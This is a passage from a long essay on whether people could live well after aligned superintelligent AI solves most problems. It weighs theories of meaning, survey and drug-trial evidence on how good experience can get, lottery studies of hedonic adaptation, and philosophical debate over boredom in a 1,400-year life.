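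The stakes are much smaller than in an actual rescue, though. Danaher accepts that people in his virtual utopia would no longer be the ones curing diseases or making the great discoveries. Games can preserve achievement, but it matters mainly to the players and their friends, and that may or may not be enough for a meaningful life.

### Whether a meaningful life has to do good

Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of meaning in life, thinks people find meaning by directing their lives towards what is good, true or beautiful, as Nelson Mandela, Albert Einstein and Dostoyevsky did. In a review of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains why this theory creates a difficulty for Bostrom. To have a meaningful life on Metz's theory, a person has to bring about some good things as well as care about them, and people can no longer do this if machines make everybody's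 efforts unnecessary.

Bostrom replies that people can also direct themselves towards the good by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating it. A solved world would give them more to appreciate and more time to appreciate it, and he asks why this shouldn't be enough. He also proposes his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". On this theory, a meaningful life serves a purpose that encompasses the whole life and extends beyond it, and people can serve such a purpose without actively producing good.

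Admiration seems at first far too easy a way to have a meaningful life. A man who spent the 1980s admiring Mandela from his armchair did not have as meaningful a life as Mandela. But part of the problem is that he could have been helping to end apartheid. If apartheid and every other injustice had already ended, nobody could accuse him of neglecting anything. His admiration would look better, although he would still not have accomplished what Mandela did.

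Metz's requirement may also be easier to meet than it appears. Suppose two swimmers reach a drowning child together, and one of them pulls her out. He has saved her life, even though the other would have done it a second later. So a person can produce something valuable without being needed. A father who cooks dinner in a solved world has still fed his children. And if only Hanna's own climb can make Emil happy, then by climbing she produces a small good that no machine could. But people would lose the chance to make a large difference to how things turn out.

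People can keep the chance to help others only if something stays wrong with the world, so anyone who wants the world to be good has to be willing to see her own help become unnecessary. Before the machines came, Hanna was a mountain-rescue volunteer who brought eleven injured people down alive. If she cared about those people, she must be glad that nobody lies injured on the mountain now, and it would be monstrous to arrange accidents so that she could feel useful again.

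This shows that Hanna should prefer the solved world, but her own life could still be poorer in one respect. Bostrom allows for this. He told Levy that meaning is only one of several values the book considers, and he suggests that pleasure and rich experience might make up for a loss of it. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against each other, so no one can judge whether they would make up for the loss. He adds that Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory of meaning is compatible with a solved world, but doesn't systematically defend that theory against its rivals.

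Hammerton is right about the gap, and it affects the conclusion. Hanna may have been better off as a rescuer with a bad knee and a leaking roof if meaning is worth a great deal, but she is far better off now if it is worth little compared with decades of intense joy. Some comparisons are easy even without a theory. Someone who cleans offices at night, sees her children for an hour a day and finds no meaning in the job would have very little to lose. The comparison is harder for people whose work matters enormously to them and to others, who are probably also the people most likely to write books on the subject.

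### Whether people owe one another a contribution

The AI Philosopher objects on moral grounds that Bostrom's utopia would turn everyone into a freeloader. Its author remembers living off his friends' lunches at school, then joining a fraternity where thirty new members had to clear tables, wash dishes and mop floors for about a hundred people. Anyone who didn't do his share became an outcast. He concludes that a functioning group has no place for people who take without giving. He doesn't think Bostrom's examples of children and retired people answer the objection, because children can play because adults work and will have to work themselves one day, while retired people have already done their share. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, similarly argues that creatures in an ecosystem either contribute to it or are parasites.

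Freeloading is wrong when it leaves other people with more work. If one member of a thirty-person fraternity skips the dishes, the other twenty-nine have more to wash. Once the house buys a dishwasher, he can watch television without wronging anybody. In a solved world, machines do the work that would otherwise fall to other people, so the duty to do one's share disappears. The objection to freeloading would return if the machines were conscious and disliked the work, because people would then be living off others and would owe them something.

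*The AI Philosopher* also claims that the only valuable things in life are the ones we earn. It argues that knowledge from a brain chip would be worth little or nothing to its owner, and that computer games stop being fun soon after a player starts using cheat codes. This is persuasive about games, for the reasons Suits gave, but much less persuasive about the rest of life. Nobody earns a sunrise or their parents' love, and someone who regained her sight through an operation wouldn't value it less because the surgeon did all the work.

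A weaker version of the objection remains. Many people want to be of use, apart from any duty, and a society of people who never did anything for one another would be a cold place. Bostrom's fifth defence partly answers this, since Hanna can still do things for Emil. But she will be giving him presents, and he won't rely on her for anything he needs to survive.

### Whether people will go on wanting to be useful

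The need for purpose may be less universal than it seems to the people who write about it. Hanson complains on Overcoming Bias that Bostrom asks in *Deep Utopia* what would satisfy people like himself, whom Hanson describes as leftist academics in rich Western societies. People in other times and places wanted honour, victory over their enemies, or many descendants, and would find little help in the book. Hanson expects the values of the far future to be stranger still. *Book review*, a GreaterWrong post about *Deep Utopia*, suggests that the values Bostrom tries to satisfy are mostly adaptations to recent conditions. The reviewer notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and thinks Bostrom should have given this more attention than his main arguments.

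If whole cultures have taught people to live well without striving for results, other people could presumably learn to do the same. But a monk who gives up ambition generally still has a demanding practice and duties within a community. His life might be better evidence for Bostrom's last two defences than for the claim that people can live well without purpose.

People could also change themselves directly. A commenter on *Book review* finds it implausible that future people would mope about no longer making breakthroughs in philosophy when they could remove the sadness. But they might not want to remove it, just as people might not want to remove their grief. If losing one's usefulness is a real loss, the sadness may be a reason to look for something to do.

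Chapman (2026) argues in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* that the worry depends on a mistake about where meaning comes from. A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster, and Chapman imagines superintelligent AI bringing one about. Some people fear they would then have nothing to look forward to. Chapman answers that meaning is found only in the present, and that hope is a way of avoiding the present. If AI took away the future as a place to look for meaning, people might notice more of what was in front of them.

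Chapman expects some meanings to fade and others to replace them, as already happens constantly. An event that once seemed life-defining may hardly matter to the same person ten years later, and the public has forgotten most of the controversies that enraged it a few years ago. He also claims that work is meaningful only for a minority. Many others enjoy the company at work but find the work itself tedious, so he suggests a greatly improved kind of village life that would offer the company without the tedium.

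His argument works well against the fear of having nothing to look forward to, but less well against the fear of not being needed, because people also experience being needed in the present. A nurse who calms a frightened patient finds meaning in it right then. New meanings may well replace that one, as Chapman expects, but past replacements are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they all appeared in a world where people depended on one another's work.

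The economist Tyler Cowen makes nearly the opposite forecast for people now alive. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, Cowen (2026) predicted "a surfeit of meaning for quite a long time". He argues that strong AI will force people to rebuild every institution, from charities to film studios, and calls this the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. He doesn't believe it will be finished in a year or two, since the United States took forty years to distribute electricity properly. He expects people to find all this meaning exhausting, and says AI has made him busier. He also thinks audiences will still care that a human wrote a philosophy or sang a love song, even where machines are technically better.

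Cowen describes a world in which human beings are still the bottleneck, so he and Bostrom could both be right, but about different periods. If rebuilding takes decades, the first generation to live with aligned AI may have too much to do, and it may be their grandchildren who have to invent rules for climbing a mountain. But an AI that could do everything better could presumably also redesign a charity, so the length of the delay depends on how much of the rebuilding people choose to do themselves.

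## How intense and how good experience could become

Bostrom suggests that pleasure and rich experience might make up for no longer being useful. Whether they could depends partly on how good experience can get. If the best day of someone's life was only slightly better than an ordinary good day, a life made up of days like that best one would be a modest improvement on common-sense utopia. But if it was a hundred times better, even a very happy life today contains only a small part of the good a human being can feel. People also disagree about whether any experience could be better than the best human moments. Surveys and personal testimony provide evidence about how good human experience gets, but claims about anything better rest mostly on inferences like Carlsmith's.

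Intensity, pleasantness and importance are different properties of an experience. A bad insect sting is intense and horrible. A warm bath can be very pleasant without being intense. The death of a parent may be one of the most important events of a person's life, but it is not pleasant. People asked about one of these properties can easily answer about another instead.

### A survey of best and worst experiences

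Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey comes from Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023). The paper's hypothesis is that the strongest pleasures people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, that the same is true of pains, and that these extremes are common enough to matter.

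Andrés Gómez-Emilsson ran the survey in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and paid each respondent $1.75. He received 110 responses and threw out 13 that seemed to come from bots or from people who weren't trying. The 2023 paper describes the respondents as highly educated because they needed a "master's qualification", which seems to be a misunderstanding. Gómez-Emilsson explains in his first write-up, *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (2019), that he asked for Amazon's "Masters" status for 90 of the 110 responses, and workers earn that status by completing tasks reliably.

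Respondents named their three most pleasurable experiences and rated each on a slider from 0 to 10. They also said how many times better the best was than the second-best. They answered the same questions about pain separately, so the results for pleasure and pain aren't mixed.

| | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio of first to second | 2 | 2 |
| Middle half of the ratios | 1.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 5 |
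| Mean ratio | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Mean slider score of the first | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| Mean slider score of the second | 8.4 | 7.7 |

Each column's ratios come from 77 people, and the slider scores come from 64 and 65 of them. The means are much higher than the medians because a few people gave very large answers, up to 99 for pleasure.

The slider scores are hard to reconcile with the ratios. If a score of 8 means twice as much pleasure as a score of 4, the scores imply that the best experience was about 1.1 times as good as the second-best, but the typical respondent called it twice as good. For pleasure, 88 per cent of respondents gave a larger ratio in words than their slider scores implied.

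Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think people run out of room at the top of a 0-to-10 happiness scale. Someone who has already given a lovely weekend an 8 has only two points left for the birth of her first child. If so, the gap between 8 and 10 may cover a great deal of happiness. They suggest that analysts try assuming that the step from 8 to 10 is as large as the step from 0 to 8, which would make a 10 twice as good as an 8. They suspect the real difference is larger still, perhaps tenfold. People in rich countries typically rate their happiness at 7 or 8. They could gain at most about 40 per cent if every point on the scale is worth the same, but several times what they have if Gómez-Emilsson and Percy are right.

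But "twice as good" may be a figure of speech, as when someone calls a film ten times better than its sequel without having measured anything. We can't tell from the survey whether the slider compressed people's answers or the ratio question inflated them. Michael Plant, a philosopher who studies wellbeing, defends the ordinary reading, in which each step on a scale represents an equal difference, because equal steps are the easiest way for people to make themselves understood. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* describes a pilot survey in which only 56 per cent of people said they used a scale that way, although the questions were about life satisfaction, which may differ from pleasure in this respect.

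Some respondents struggled with the questions. Of the 77 people with usable ratios for pleasure, 13 gave their second-best experience a higher slider score than their best. Seven others had already been excluded because they gave a ratio between 0 and 1, which would make the best experience worse than the second-best. The question may have confused them. The 2019 write-up quotes it the wrong way round, as asking how many times better the second experience was than the first. If respondents saw that wording, an answer of 0.5 made sense.

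Gómez-Emilsson and Percy made several choices that counted against their own hypothesis. They left out people who gave ratios of 100 or more, and they asked for the slider scores first, which probably encouraged smaller ratios. Gómez-Emilsson's organisation, the Qualia Research Institute, paid for the work, and he and Percy call it a pilot that needs a larger follow-up.

### What a long-tailed scale would mean

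Suppose Ana ranks the ten best experiences of her life, and each is twice as good as the one below it. The best is then 2⁹, or 512, times as good as the tenth. It is also slightly better than the other nine combined, which add up to 511 times the value of the tenth.

Small changes in the ratio make a vast difference to this result.

| Each experience compared with the one below | The best compared with the tenth |
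|---|---|
| 1.1 times as good | 2.4 times as good |
| 1.5 times as good | 38 times as good |
| 2 times as good | 512 times as good |

The first row roughly follows from the slider scores, and the last from the median answer in words. So the same people's answers about the same memories support both the view that the best moments are a bit better than other good ones and the view that they are hundreds of times better.

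The figure of 512 also depends on the doubling continuing all the way down the list. The published ratios compare only the first experience with the second, and in a long-tailed distribution the largest gap tends to be at the top. Take a simple distribution of this kind, in which half of the experiences that reach any given level also reach twice that level. Ana's best experience is then as likely as not to be at least twice as good as her second-best, which matches the survey. Now compare it with her tenth:

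1. Nine of her experiences are better than the tenth.
2. Each of the nine has a chance of 1/x of being at least x times as good as the tenth.
3. The chance that all nine fall short of x is therefore (1 − 1/x)⁹.
4. This chance is one half when x is about 13.5.

So her best experience would typically be 13 or 14 times as good as her tenth best. That is far less than 512 times, but still a big enough difference to make her best moments well worth having more of.

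Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also found in simulations that a long-tailed distribution of experiences fitted the answers better than a bell curve did. This is evidence about feelings only if people's numbers track their feelings. Respondents who talk loosely would also give a lot of 2s, a few 10s and an occasional 50. They also rescaled all the results to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the comparison covers the shape of the distributions, not the size of the ratios.

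### What the ratios might be measuring

Gómez-Emilsson acknowledges that the survey didn't specify whether people should think of the best minute of their lives or the best month, so Ana's list could easily mix brief experiences with long ones. The most common answers were falling in love, with 42 mentions, and the birth of a child, with 41. Sex had 19 and graduating from college had 13. Falling in love may last all summer, while a graduation ceremony is mostly sitting still. People presumably chose graduation because of what it meant to them, so some of the ratios may describe importance more than pleasure.

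A deeper problem is that nobody has a unit of pleasure, as Knutsson pointed out about hedonium. Percy devised a thought experiment to show that a person's range of pleasure still has a real size. Ana starts in a neutral state, and an experimenter very gradually increases her pleasure. He adds one to a count each time she notices a difference and stops when she can no longer notice any increase. If the count is much higher than it would have been with a narrower range of feeling, Ana has more room for pleasure, regardless of how a pleasure scale is numbered.

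This does show that the question is meaningful, but the number of noticeable steps needn't equal how many times better Ana's best experience is than her mildest. If Weber's law holds for pleasure and she notices only increases of at least 10 per cent, a hundredfold increase contains 48 noticeable steps. Someone could call her best experience 48 times as good as her mildest, or a hundred times as good. Gómez-Emilsson argues that the larger number measures the feeling and the smaller one measures only our ability to tell feelings apart. He may be right, but people would report the same steps if he were wrong.

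The pain scales he cites don't settle it. Justin Schmidt, an entomologist who let over 80 species of insect sting him, rated the pain from 1 to 4 and said that each level was about ten times as bad as the one before. That would make the worst stings about a thousand times as painful as the mildest. Schmidt was unusually well placed to compare stings, but he had no unit of pain either. His scale is also weak evidence about pleasure, since the worst pains may well be stronger than the greatest pleasures.

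### People who would have given years of their lives

Asking what people would give up for an experience avoids some of these difficulties. Bertrand Russell wrote in his autobiography that he would often have given the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky had epilepsy, and Moorhouse and MacAskill quote a passage describing a happiness so great that a few seconds of it would be worth ten years of life.

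Ten years contain about 315 million seconds, so if the bliss lasted five seconds, each would have to be worth about 63 million ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both statements are probably hyperbole and doubt that either man would have died a decade earlier to feel it again, which seems right. It is also unclear how much the second statement reports real experience, because Gómez-Emilsson attributes nearly the same sentence to Prince Myshkin in Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*. Russell's statement is ambiguous too, because a man who would give up everything for a few hours with someone he loves may want her much more than he wants the feeling.

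Other people with epilepsy who weren't writing fiction describe similar seizures, though. Gómez-Emilsson quotes interviews by the researcher Picard, whose patients spoke of heightened self-awareness, physical wellbeing and intense joy. One 64-year-old woman described an "immense joy" that was "above physical sensations". Only a minority of people with temporal lobe epilepsy have such seizures, and some feel terrible pain instead. But a brain that usually produces ordinary experiences can evidently produce extraordinary joy for a few seconds when its electrical activity changes. This is better evidence than the survey that ordinary happiness is far from the limit, although it doesn't show how many times greater the limit is.

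### Psilocybin and the most meaningful experiences

Trials of psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, give more systematic evidence than testimony. In 2006 Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported on 36 volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen. Most of them had one session with a high dose of psilocybin and another with methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, without knowing which drug they were getting. Two months later, 67 per cent rated the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives.

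One day with a drug ranked remarkably high, but the volunteers were rating how meaningful it was, not how enjoyable. Some compared the session to the birth of a first child, and some to the death of a parent. Eleven of the 36 felt strong or extreme fear at some point during it. An experience can be both frightening and deeply meaningful, so the 67 per cent figure doesn't show how many volunteers had one of the most enjoyable experiences of their lives.

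The volunteers were also likely to find meaning in the experience. They all took some part in religious or spiritual activities, and they had signed up for a study of a mind-altering drug. They knew they would receive psilocybin at least once, and a high dose is hard to mistake for Ritalin. Many must have guessed when they had taken it and then had the kind of experience they were hoping for. Their hope doesn't make the experience fake, since hope also helps make a wedding wonderful, but people chosen at random would probably give lower ratings.

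Four of Gómez-Emilsson's 97 respondents listed MDMA among their three best experiences. If about 12 per cent of the respondents had ever taken it, as he estimates from other surveys, then roughly a third of those who had tried it listed it. That would be a striking proportion, but four people are too few to rely on, and nobody asked the others whether they had taken it.

He has also asked people who have taken 5-MeO-DMT, a very powerful psychedelic, how intense it was. They usually said a strong dose was at least a hundred times as intense as everyday experience. Even if they were right, they were describing only intensity, and such an intense experience could be terrifying as well as blissful. To make lives better, people would need to be able to raise pleasantness along with intensity.

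### Deep meditation

Some Buddhist meditators report states of absorption called jhanas, which they reach through concentration, without drugs. In a description that Gómez-Emilsson quotes, pleasant sensations in the body grow until they "explode into a state of ecstasy", and pain in the legs or knees disappears. This is the first of eight or nine stages, and the later ones are supposed to be more refined and further from ordinary excitement. If meditators are right to prefer the later stages, the best experiences may not be the most intense, and a civilisation that only increased intensity could miss them.

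Much of the evidence is testimony from people who have practised meditation for years. Those who found it dull have mostly given up, and those who continued have learned from their teachers what to expect to feel. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* also cites a 2013 case study by Hagerty and colleagues, who recorded brain activity during ecstatic meditation and concluded that the meditator was stimulating the brain's reward system. The recordings are useful because they show that something measurable happens in the brain, which the meditator's later description can't show. But a case study can't show how many people could learn to do this. Activity in the reward system could also reflect wanting rather than liking, because the brain's systems for the two overlap there.

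If the reports are accurate, jhanas are especially promising because skilled meditators can apparently return to them at will, whereas seizures are dangerous and people can have a first child only once. Aligned AI might help far more people learn to reach these states, or find out which brain changes matter and produce them directly. Whether people could, or would want to, spend their whole lives in such states is a separate question.

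### Whether there is room above the human range

All of this evidence comes from human brains. Even if Dostoevsky's seizures were a million times better than an ordinary afternoon, they might have been as good as any experience can be. To argue that better experiences are possible, we need some idea of what limits how good human experiences get.

Plant suggests that evolution kept the limits on how intense feelings can be low. Feeling things uses energy, so animals should have evolved feelings just strong enough to make them act. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that many reasons for pleasure occasionally coincide, and a brain needs a wide range of intensity to register each of them when they do. Their reply is plausible, but it isn't obvious that evolution would have favored extra range that animals hardly ever use.

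If Plant is right, though, there is probably more room above the human range. A limit that exists because energy was scarce for our ancestors wouldn't bind a civilisation with plenty of energy. Neurons also limit how active a brain can be, because each one has to recover briefly after firing before it can fire again. A mind made of something else might not have this limit. So the best reasons for thinking that human pleasure has a low ceiling also suggest that other minds could exceed it.

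They could exceed it only if pleasure grows with whatever the designers increase. In macaque monkeys, bursts of brain activity vary enormously in size, and a few are very large. Gómez-Emilsson takes this as a hint that the intensity of feelings varies in the same way. But large bursts might carry information or control movement, and the monkeys couldn't report whether they felt pleasure during them.

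### Why physics sets no useful limit

Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that physics limits the total value a civilisation can create to a finite, though almost unimaginably large, amount. They assume that physics as we now understand it is broadly correct, that nothing travels faster than light, and that people and other beings with values are physical.

The argument begins with economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 100,000 years, it would become 10⁸⁶⁰ times larger. In that time, people could at best settle the Milky Way. If they turned its entire mass into human beings at once, there would be about 4 × 10⁴⁰ of them. Even if each produced a million dollars' worth of value a year, growth over the whole period would average only about 0.08 per cent a year. The volume of space people can reach grows at most with the cube of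 time, so it eventually falls behind any steady percentage growth.

They then extend the argument from wealth to value of any kind. They count something as valuable only if it could affect some choice. A finite region of space can be arranged in only finitely many ways, so the best arrangement is a finite number of steps above the worst.

A large enough finite number can represent some preferences that seem infinite. Suppose someone would rather have one banana than any number of blueberries. Sandberg and Manheim note that the Milky Way has enough mass for only about 3 × 10⁴⁵ blueberries. Someone who values a blueberry at 1 and a banana at slightly more than that number makes exactly the same choices as someone who thinks bananas are infinitely better. A large enough finite number could also represent Russell's preference, if he really preferred a few hours of ecstasy to any number of pleasant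 afternoons.

Someone could also treat an outcome as infinitely valuable by preferring any chance of it, however small, to a guaranteed benefit. Sandberg and Manheim reply that a chance can be so small that no evidence in the universe could convince a person the outcome had happened. They think it makes no sense to base a decision on such a chance.

Commenters on *The Upper Limit of Value*, Manheim's post announcing the paper, mostly questioned the physics. One suggested that people might be able to create new universes. Another thought there was more than a 0.1 per cent chance that physics is wrong in a way that permits infinities, enough to make the expected value infinite. Manheim answered that physics would have to be wrong in very specific ways, and that pursuing this possibility would mean neglecting an enormous finite value that is almost certainly available. This is sensible practical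 advice, but it doesn't refute the expected-value calculation.

Whoever is right about infinity, the argument limits only what choices can represent, and we can infer very little from it about how good a single experience could be. The numbers in the banana example represent choices, and anyone could double them all without changing a choice or making a banana taste better. Sandberg and Manheim even consider a person whose experience of some good is infinitely better than someone else's, and say that a finite number could still represent every choice that depends on it.

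The limit is also far too high to be useful. It would allow a galaxy with the mass of 4 × 10⁴⁰ people to contain either a single mind much happier than anyone alive or an immense number of people who are each about as happy as Ana. The speed of light may restrict a single experience more than the supply of matter does. The parts of a mind may have to affect one another to share an experience, and a signal would take about 100,000 years to cross a mind as wide as the Milky Way. A mind the size of a house would avoid that delay, but nobody knows how good its best moment could be.

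## Whether enjoyment would wear out

Even a mind the size of a house might tire of its most marvellous experience by the thousandth time. Enjoyment could fade because people get used to better conditions, so that good health or a beautiful home stops making them feel any better. It could also fade because they live so long that they run out of things worth doing. Either can happen without the other. Someone may stop noticing a new house within a year but still have plenty of plans, or enjoy every breakfast but have nothing they want to do afterwards.

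Psychologists have measured how far people get used to changes. Whether people who lived much longer would run out of things to do is mostly a question for philosophers, because the longest recorded life lasted 122 years.

### How far people get used to better conditions

It is useful to stop noticing constant things, because a brain that kept reacting to a ticking clock would have less attention for a footstep on the stairs. The theory of hedonic adaptation applies the same reasoning to happiness.

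Philip Brickman and two colleagues made the theory famous in 1978. They compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas, and the winners weren't significantly happier. They also questioned 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents, and this group was clearly less happy. They rated their present happiness at about 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, while the comparison group rated theirs at about 3.8. Even so, popular accounts often present the study as proof that paralysis makes no lasting difference to happiness.

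The researchers questioned everyone only once, so nobody knows how happy the winners had been before they won. The sample was also very small. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, convert the result into the effect of winning $100,000 and get a rise in happiness of 0.014 standard deviations, give or take about 0.05. A standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary, was about 1.8 points on a 0-to-10 happiness question in Sweden. The Illinois winners had received almost $1.2 million each on average. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, the results fit anything from a fall of 0.4 standard deviations to a rise of 0.7, so they can't show whether the winners adapted completely or had a large and lasting gain.

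Lindqvist and his colleagues ran their own, much larger study. In 2016 Sweden's statistics office surveyed people who had played one of three lotteries 5 to 22 years earlier, and 3,362 replied. The researchers compared only players who had the same chance of each prize. In one lottery, they matched every big winner with four players of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets. In the other two, winners went on a television show where another draw decided how much they got. The invitation letter didn't mention lotteries, so winners were less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

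| | Effect of winning $100,000, in standard deviations | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 |

On these figures, a prize of $400,000 raises life satisfaction by about 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale. It raises happiness by about 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. Lindqvist and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, $100,000 does roughly as much for people as cutting their daily commute by 25 to 40 minutes.

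The gain in life satisfaction from winning the lottery showed no sign of fading. It was 0.058 standard deviations among people who had played at least 11 years before the survey, though early and late winners may differ in other ways. Some of the gain evidently lasts, but nobody in the survey had won within the past five years, so part of an initial gain could have disappeared before the survey.

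The weak results for happiness and mental health are harder to interpret. The winners may have felt much happier at first and then got used to being rich, or the money may never have done much for their everyday mood. Only a survey soon after the win could show which happened. Some smaller studies did question winners sooner and reported much bigger effects, but those effects are hard to believe. One study followed 137 British winners whose prizes averaged under $9,000. Its result implies that $100,000 would improve mental health by nearly three standard deviations, enough to put an average person ahead of almost everyone else in the country.

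Panel studies question the same people year after year, so researchers can compare their answers before and after a major life event. Lindqvist and colleagues compared their lottery results with British panel data on unemployment, divorce, widowhood, marriage and the birth of a child. Within a year, each event had a large effect compared with the long-run effect of winning $100,000. Between 5 and 17 years later, most effects were closer in size to the lottery's, although the estimates are imprecise. Unemployment was the exception and still did a lot of damage. Disability seems to have lasting effects too. The psychologist Richard Lucas followed people in German and British panels for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Their wellbeing fell by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations and recovered very little.

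So people adapt, but only partly, and how much depends on what has changed. On average, they recover from most of the pain of losing a husband or wife, but much less from losing their job or their health. This suggests that in an aligned future, curing disabling illnesses would leave people lastingly better off, while making comfortable people richer might do little for how they feel. The finding about unemployment may not apply to a world without jobs, because it comes from societies where most other people work and where losing a job also means losing money and status.

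A hedonist should be less impressed by the lottery results than a desire theorist. Life satisfaction is a judgement about how one's life is going, but a hedonist cares about mood, which hardly changed. A desire theorist can give the judgement more weight, because people who say they are satisfied are partly reporting that they have what they want. Neither can learn much from these studies about raising baseline mood biologically, since a lottery prize doesn't act directly on the brain.

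### A life of 1,400 years

None of these studies followed people for longer than 22 years, and aligned AI might make lives far longer than that. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates how long. In developed countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has a 0.05 to 0.08 per cent chance of dying in any given year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Suppose medicine could keep everyone's risk at 0.07 per cent. When the yearly risk never changes, life expectancy is one divided by the risk:

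1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years.

Lifespans would vary widely around this average. Half of all people would have less than about 990 years to live, and one in ten would have more than 3,200. Bostrom calls the estimate conservative, because superintelligent AI could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. People who ran as software and kept backup copies could live far longer.

He uses the figure to ask how much risk from AI would be acceptable to people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Launching superintelligence immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone was below about 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years. This simple version of the calculation counts the thirteenth century of a life as much as the first. If boredom made only 200 of those years worth having, the threshold would fall to 80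 per cent.

In 1,400 years, someone could read about 73,000 novels at one a week and have seventy careers by changing every twenty years.

### Williams's argument that anyone would run out

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearable. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek in which a sixteenth-century court physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos, and she stays 42 for three hundred years. By the age of 342 she is cold and bored, and singing and silence have become the same to her. She refuses another dose and dies. The average life in Bostrom's calculation would be four times as long as hers.

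Williams's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A man who isn't sure he wants to go on living may still want a painkiller for his toothache, because he wants not to be in pain for as long as he is alive. Williams called a desire categorical if it gives someone a reason to be alive in the first place, as wanting to finish a symphony might. The argument then goes as follows:

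1. A person needs categorical desires to have a reason to go on living.
2. Her character limits which ones she can have.
3. If her character stays the same, an endless life will eventually include everything that could matter to someone like her, and after that she will be bored.
4. If her character changes enough to give her new interests, her future no longer serves the aims that made her want to live on, and she may not even be the same person.
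5. So in neither case does she have good reason to want an endless life.

Elina is a poor test of step 3. She is the only person with the elixir, she lives under false names, and everyone she gets close to grows old and dies. If everybody lived for centuries, she could have kept her friends. Williams also needs the claim to hold for every possible character, and people differ greatly in how easily they get bored. Even if everyone would eventually run out of interests, it might take far longer than 1,400 years.

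Step 4 has a different weakness. A woman of 20 generally hopes to reach 80, even though she expects to care about different things by then. At 80 she might want another 60 years for the sake of people she hadn't met at 20. If at each stage of her life she has reasons to want the next, there may be no age at which she would be better off dying. Williams could still be right that at 20 she has little reason to look forward to being 1,300, but that wouldn't make her life at 1,300 any worse.

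### Pleasures that survive repetition

The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in 1994 with "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad". He grants that some pleasures exhaust themselves. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove to herself that she can do it may never want to climb it again. But other pleasures, such as good food, sex, music and prayer, are repeatable. Fischer sees no reason why a varied mixture of them, suitably spread out, should become boring in an endless life when it doesn't in an ordinary one.

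Spreading pleasures out helps a great deal to keep them from wearing out. Suppose someone has 500 favourite pleasures and returns to each every ten years. She enjoys one of them nearly every week, but in 1,400 years she hears her favourite string quartet only 140 times, which is as often as some music lovers hear a favourite piece in a decade.

Williams could answer that repeatable pleasures are good for someone who is going to be alive anyway but don't give her a reason to live. Corliss Lamont, another defender of long life, said he had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. Thirst makes water pleasant again every day, but hardly anyone lives for the next glass. Williams's answer is less convincing about other repeatable pleasures. An old man may have finished everything he set out to do and still want to live until spring so he can sit in the garden with his wife again.

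Other philosophers point to desires that nobody could exhaust. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and says it is hard to imagine her finishing. It also mentions the desire for love and friendship. Fischer, writing later with a colleague, adds projects such as curing diseases, since new viruses keep appearing. In an aligned future, curing diseases is the weakest example, because machines would presumably deal with the viruses, and they might finish the physics too. Friendship is a better example, because it would be very odd to say that one had had enough friends and had nothing more to gain from them.

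Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, doubts that a supply of new things is enough. Someone who has seen billions of great paintings can always find one she hasn't seen, but it may no longer engage her. Fischer and his colleague think people who argue this way imagine life as a library with a fixed number of books, but people keep writing more. Publishers already bring out far more than 73,000 books a year, so the weekly reader would never catch up. They also reply that a painting offers an experience as well as an insight, and someone can still value the experience once the insight is familiar.

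That reply works for a favourite painting, but the millionth detective story could be new without being different in any way the reader cares about. Even with a film she loves, a viewer may have seen everything worthwhile by the hundredth viewing, in which case her boredom isn't a failure to pay attention. A person might come to feel, perhaps correctly, that life as a whole has nothing more to offer her.

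A long life could also lose its urgency. The philosopher Todd May points out that someone with endless time would never have to choose between becoming a novelist and a philosopher. He counts avoiding regret over such choices as a benefit, but expects friendships and family ties to become less serious because less would be at stake. Some of this might also happen in a life of 1,400 years, but many deadlines have nothing to do with death. A child is six for only one year, and a friendship may not survive a thirty-year wait for an answer to a letter.

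*Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene 2017) disputes the claim that boredom would be unavoidable if people lived much longer. Jeremy Wisnewski has suggested that an exhausted interest can revive after a dull period, but a critic replied that his examples don't show this. The argument continued in 2024, when Fischer and Stephen Cave published a book-length debate on whether to choose to live forever.

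Fischer's argument seems stronger than Williams's for a life of about 1,400 years. Williams is right only if everyone would run out of interests, and a person with friends, a few hundred well-spaced pleasures and some curiosity could probably stay interested for that long. Neither view has much support for a life of a million years.

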